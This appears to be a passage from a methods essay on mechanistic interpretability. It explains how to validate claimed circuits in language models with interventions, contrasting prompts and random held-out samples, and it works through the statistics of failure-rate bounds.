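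The researchers then make predictions about prompts they did not use to develop the claim. They predict the effects of interventions as well as the output, because a different mechanism could produce the same output. For Chicago, the proposed mechanism predicts "Springfield", but so would a direct association between Chicago and Springfield. If the proposed mechanism is right, replacing the features for Illinois with features for California should change the answer to "Sacramento", while suppressing the same number of unrelated features by a similar amount should leave the original answer unchanged. The researchers decide in advance how large a change counts as a success.

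The test also needs contrasting prompts, on which the mechanism should behave differently or not operate at all. The results on specificity show that parts that matter for naming capitals might matter just as much for addition. If the features for Illinois are part of the mechanism, suppressing them should have little effect on the model's answer to a prompt about the colour of a banana. Some contrasts can separate rival explanations. The largest part of Kansas City is in Missouri, so a model that finds the state should answer "Jefferson City", while one that follows the words in the name might answer "Topeka". Mechanisms that correctly predict errors, like the one Gao and colleagues found for closing brackets, are better supported than mechanisms tested only on easy cases.

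Finally, the researchers count the failures over the whole sample. They include any prompt whose trace consists mostly of error nodes, at least as a case that doesn't support the claim. Failures with something in common can also be informative. For example, if the mechanism fails only for cities that are state capitals, the class contains two families of prompts, and the researchers can state a narrower claim and test it on new prompts.

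Birardi (2025), in *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, carried out part of such a test. The method starts with the attribution graph of one prompt. A language model suggests concepts that might be involved and writes new prompts that keep the sentence structure but change the content. A program measures how each feature responds to these prompts and groups the features by explicit rules. For example, a feature that peaks on the same word in at least 80% of the prompts counts as a detector for that word. The program drops features that meet their group's conditions on fewer than 60% of the new prompts, typically 5–10% of the candidates.

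Labelling features with fixed rules and varied prompts is better than labelling them by their role in one graph. In a test that swapped one entity for another, such as Texas for California, early-layer features transferred at a rate of 64%. Features that promote a particular output were in later layers and were more specialised. This pattern is expected if "Dallas" and "Oakland" share some early processing and then lead to different answers.

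But Birardi did not define a class of inputs or intervene on the features, and described the validation as correlational. Birardi chose the five starting prompts, two of them about state capitals, "to illustrate method across diverse domains", and had low confidence that the method would work unchanged on long chains of reasoning or adversarial prompts. The method found no valid groups for a French prompt when the new prompts were in English.

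### How many prompts are enough

Suppose that the mechanism fails on a share *p* of the prompts in the class. If researchers pick *n* prompts at random, the chance that it holds on all of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For large *n*, this is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A few values show how slowly the evidence builds up:

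| Random prompts tested, with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 30 | about 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

If a mechanism fits one randomly chosen prompt, the upper bound on its failure rate is 95% at 95% confidence, because a mechanism that failed on 95 of every 100 prompts would still fit a random prompt one time in 20. This bound applies only to a prompt that the researchers tested after stating the mechanism. The prompt from which they derived it fits automatically, so it doesn't count as a trial, and the calculation gives no limit on the failure rate.

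If one of 30 prompts fails, the upper bound on the failure rate rises from about 10% to about 15%. The bound is the highest rate that the results leave plausible, so the true rate may be much lower. A bound of 10% may be good enough for a general account of how a model recalls capitals, but a safety team that relies on a mechanism for refusing dangerous requests would want a far lower one, and would have to test many more prompts.

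The arithmetic covers only what we learn from sampling. We can also have reasons to expect a mechanism to hold for other prompts that don't come from sampling. For example, the argument that no feature can detect a sum in one step from the two separate numbers follows from how the local replacement model works.

It also assumes that the prompts are independent random draws from the class, which traced prompts seldom are. Researchers usually choose them because the model answers correctly, the topic is interesting or the graph is easy to read. This can make a rare mechanism look common. Suppose a mechanism operates on only 10% of the prompts in a class, and a researcher traces 20 random prompts and publishes the clearest example. The chance that at least one of the 20 shows the mechanism is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. A reader who sees only the published trace cannot tell this case from one in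 which all 20 traces agreed.

Templates cause a similar problem. Wang and colleagues measured GPT-2 small on 100,000 IOI sentences, but generated them from 15 templates. If a mechanism depends on the wording, changing the names and places adds little information, so the sample is closer to 15 trials than to 100,000. Fifteen successes in 15 trials would give an upper bound of 18% on the failure rate, and only if the templates were a random sample of wordings.

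Researchers can still publish the clearest trace, provided that they also test the mechanism on a random sample they set aside beforehand and report how many prompts in that sample fit. Franco and colleagues traced 3,000 prompts with ACC++, an automatic method, so a sample of 300 is feasible for such methods. Interpreting a graph by hand takes an experienced analyst about two hours, so 300 prompts would take 600 hours. It would be faster to interpret a few graphs closely, use them to predict the effect of an intervention, and run only that intervention on the rest of the sample.
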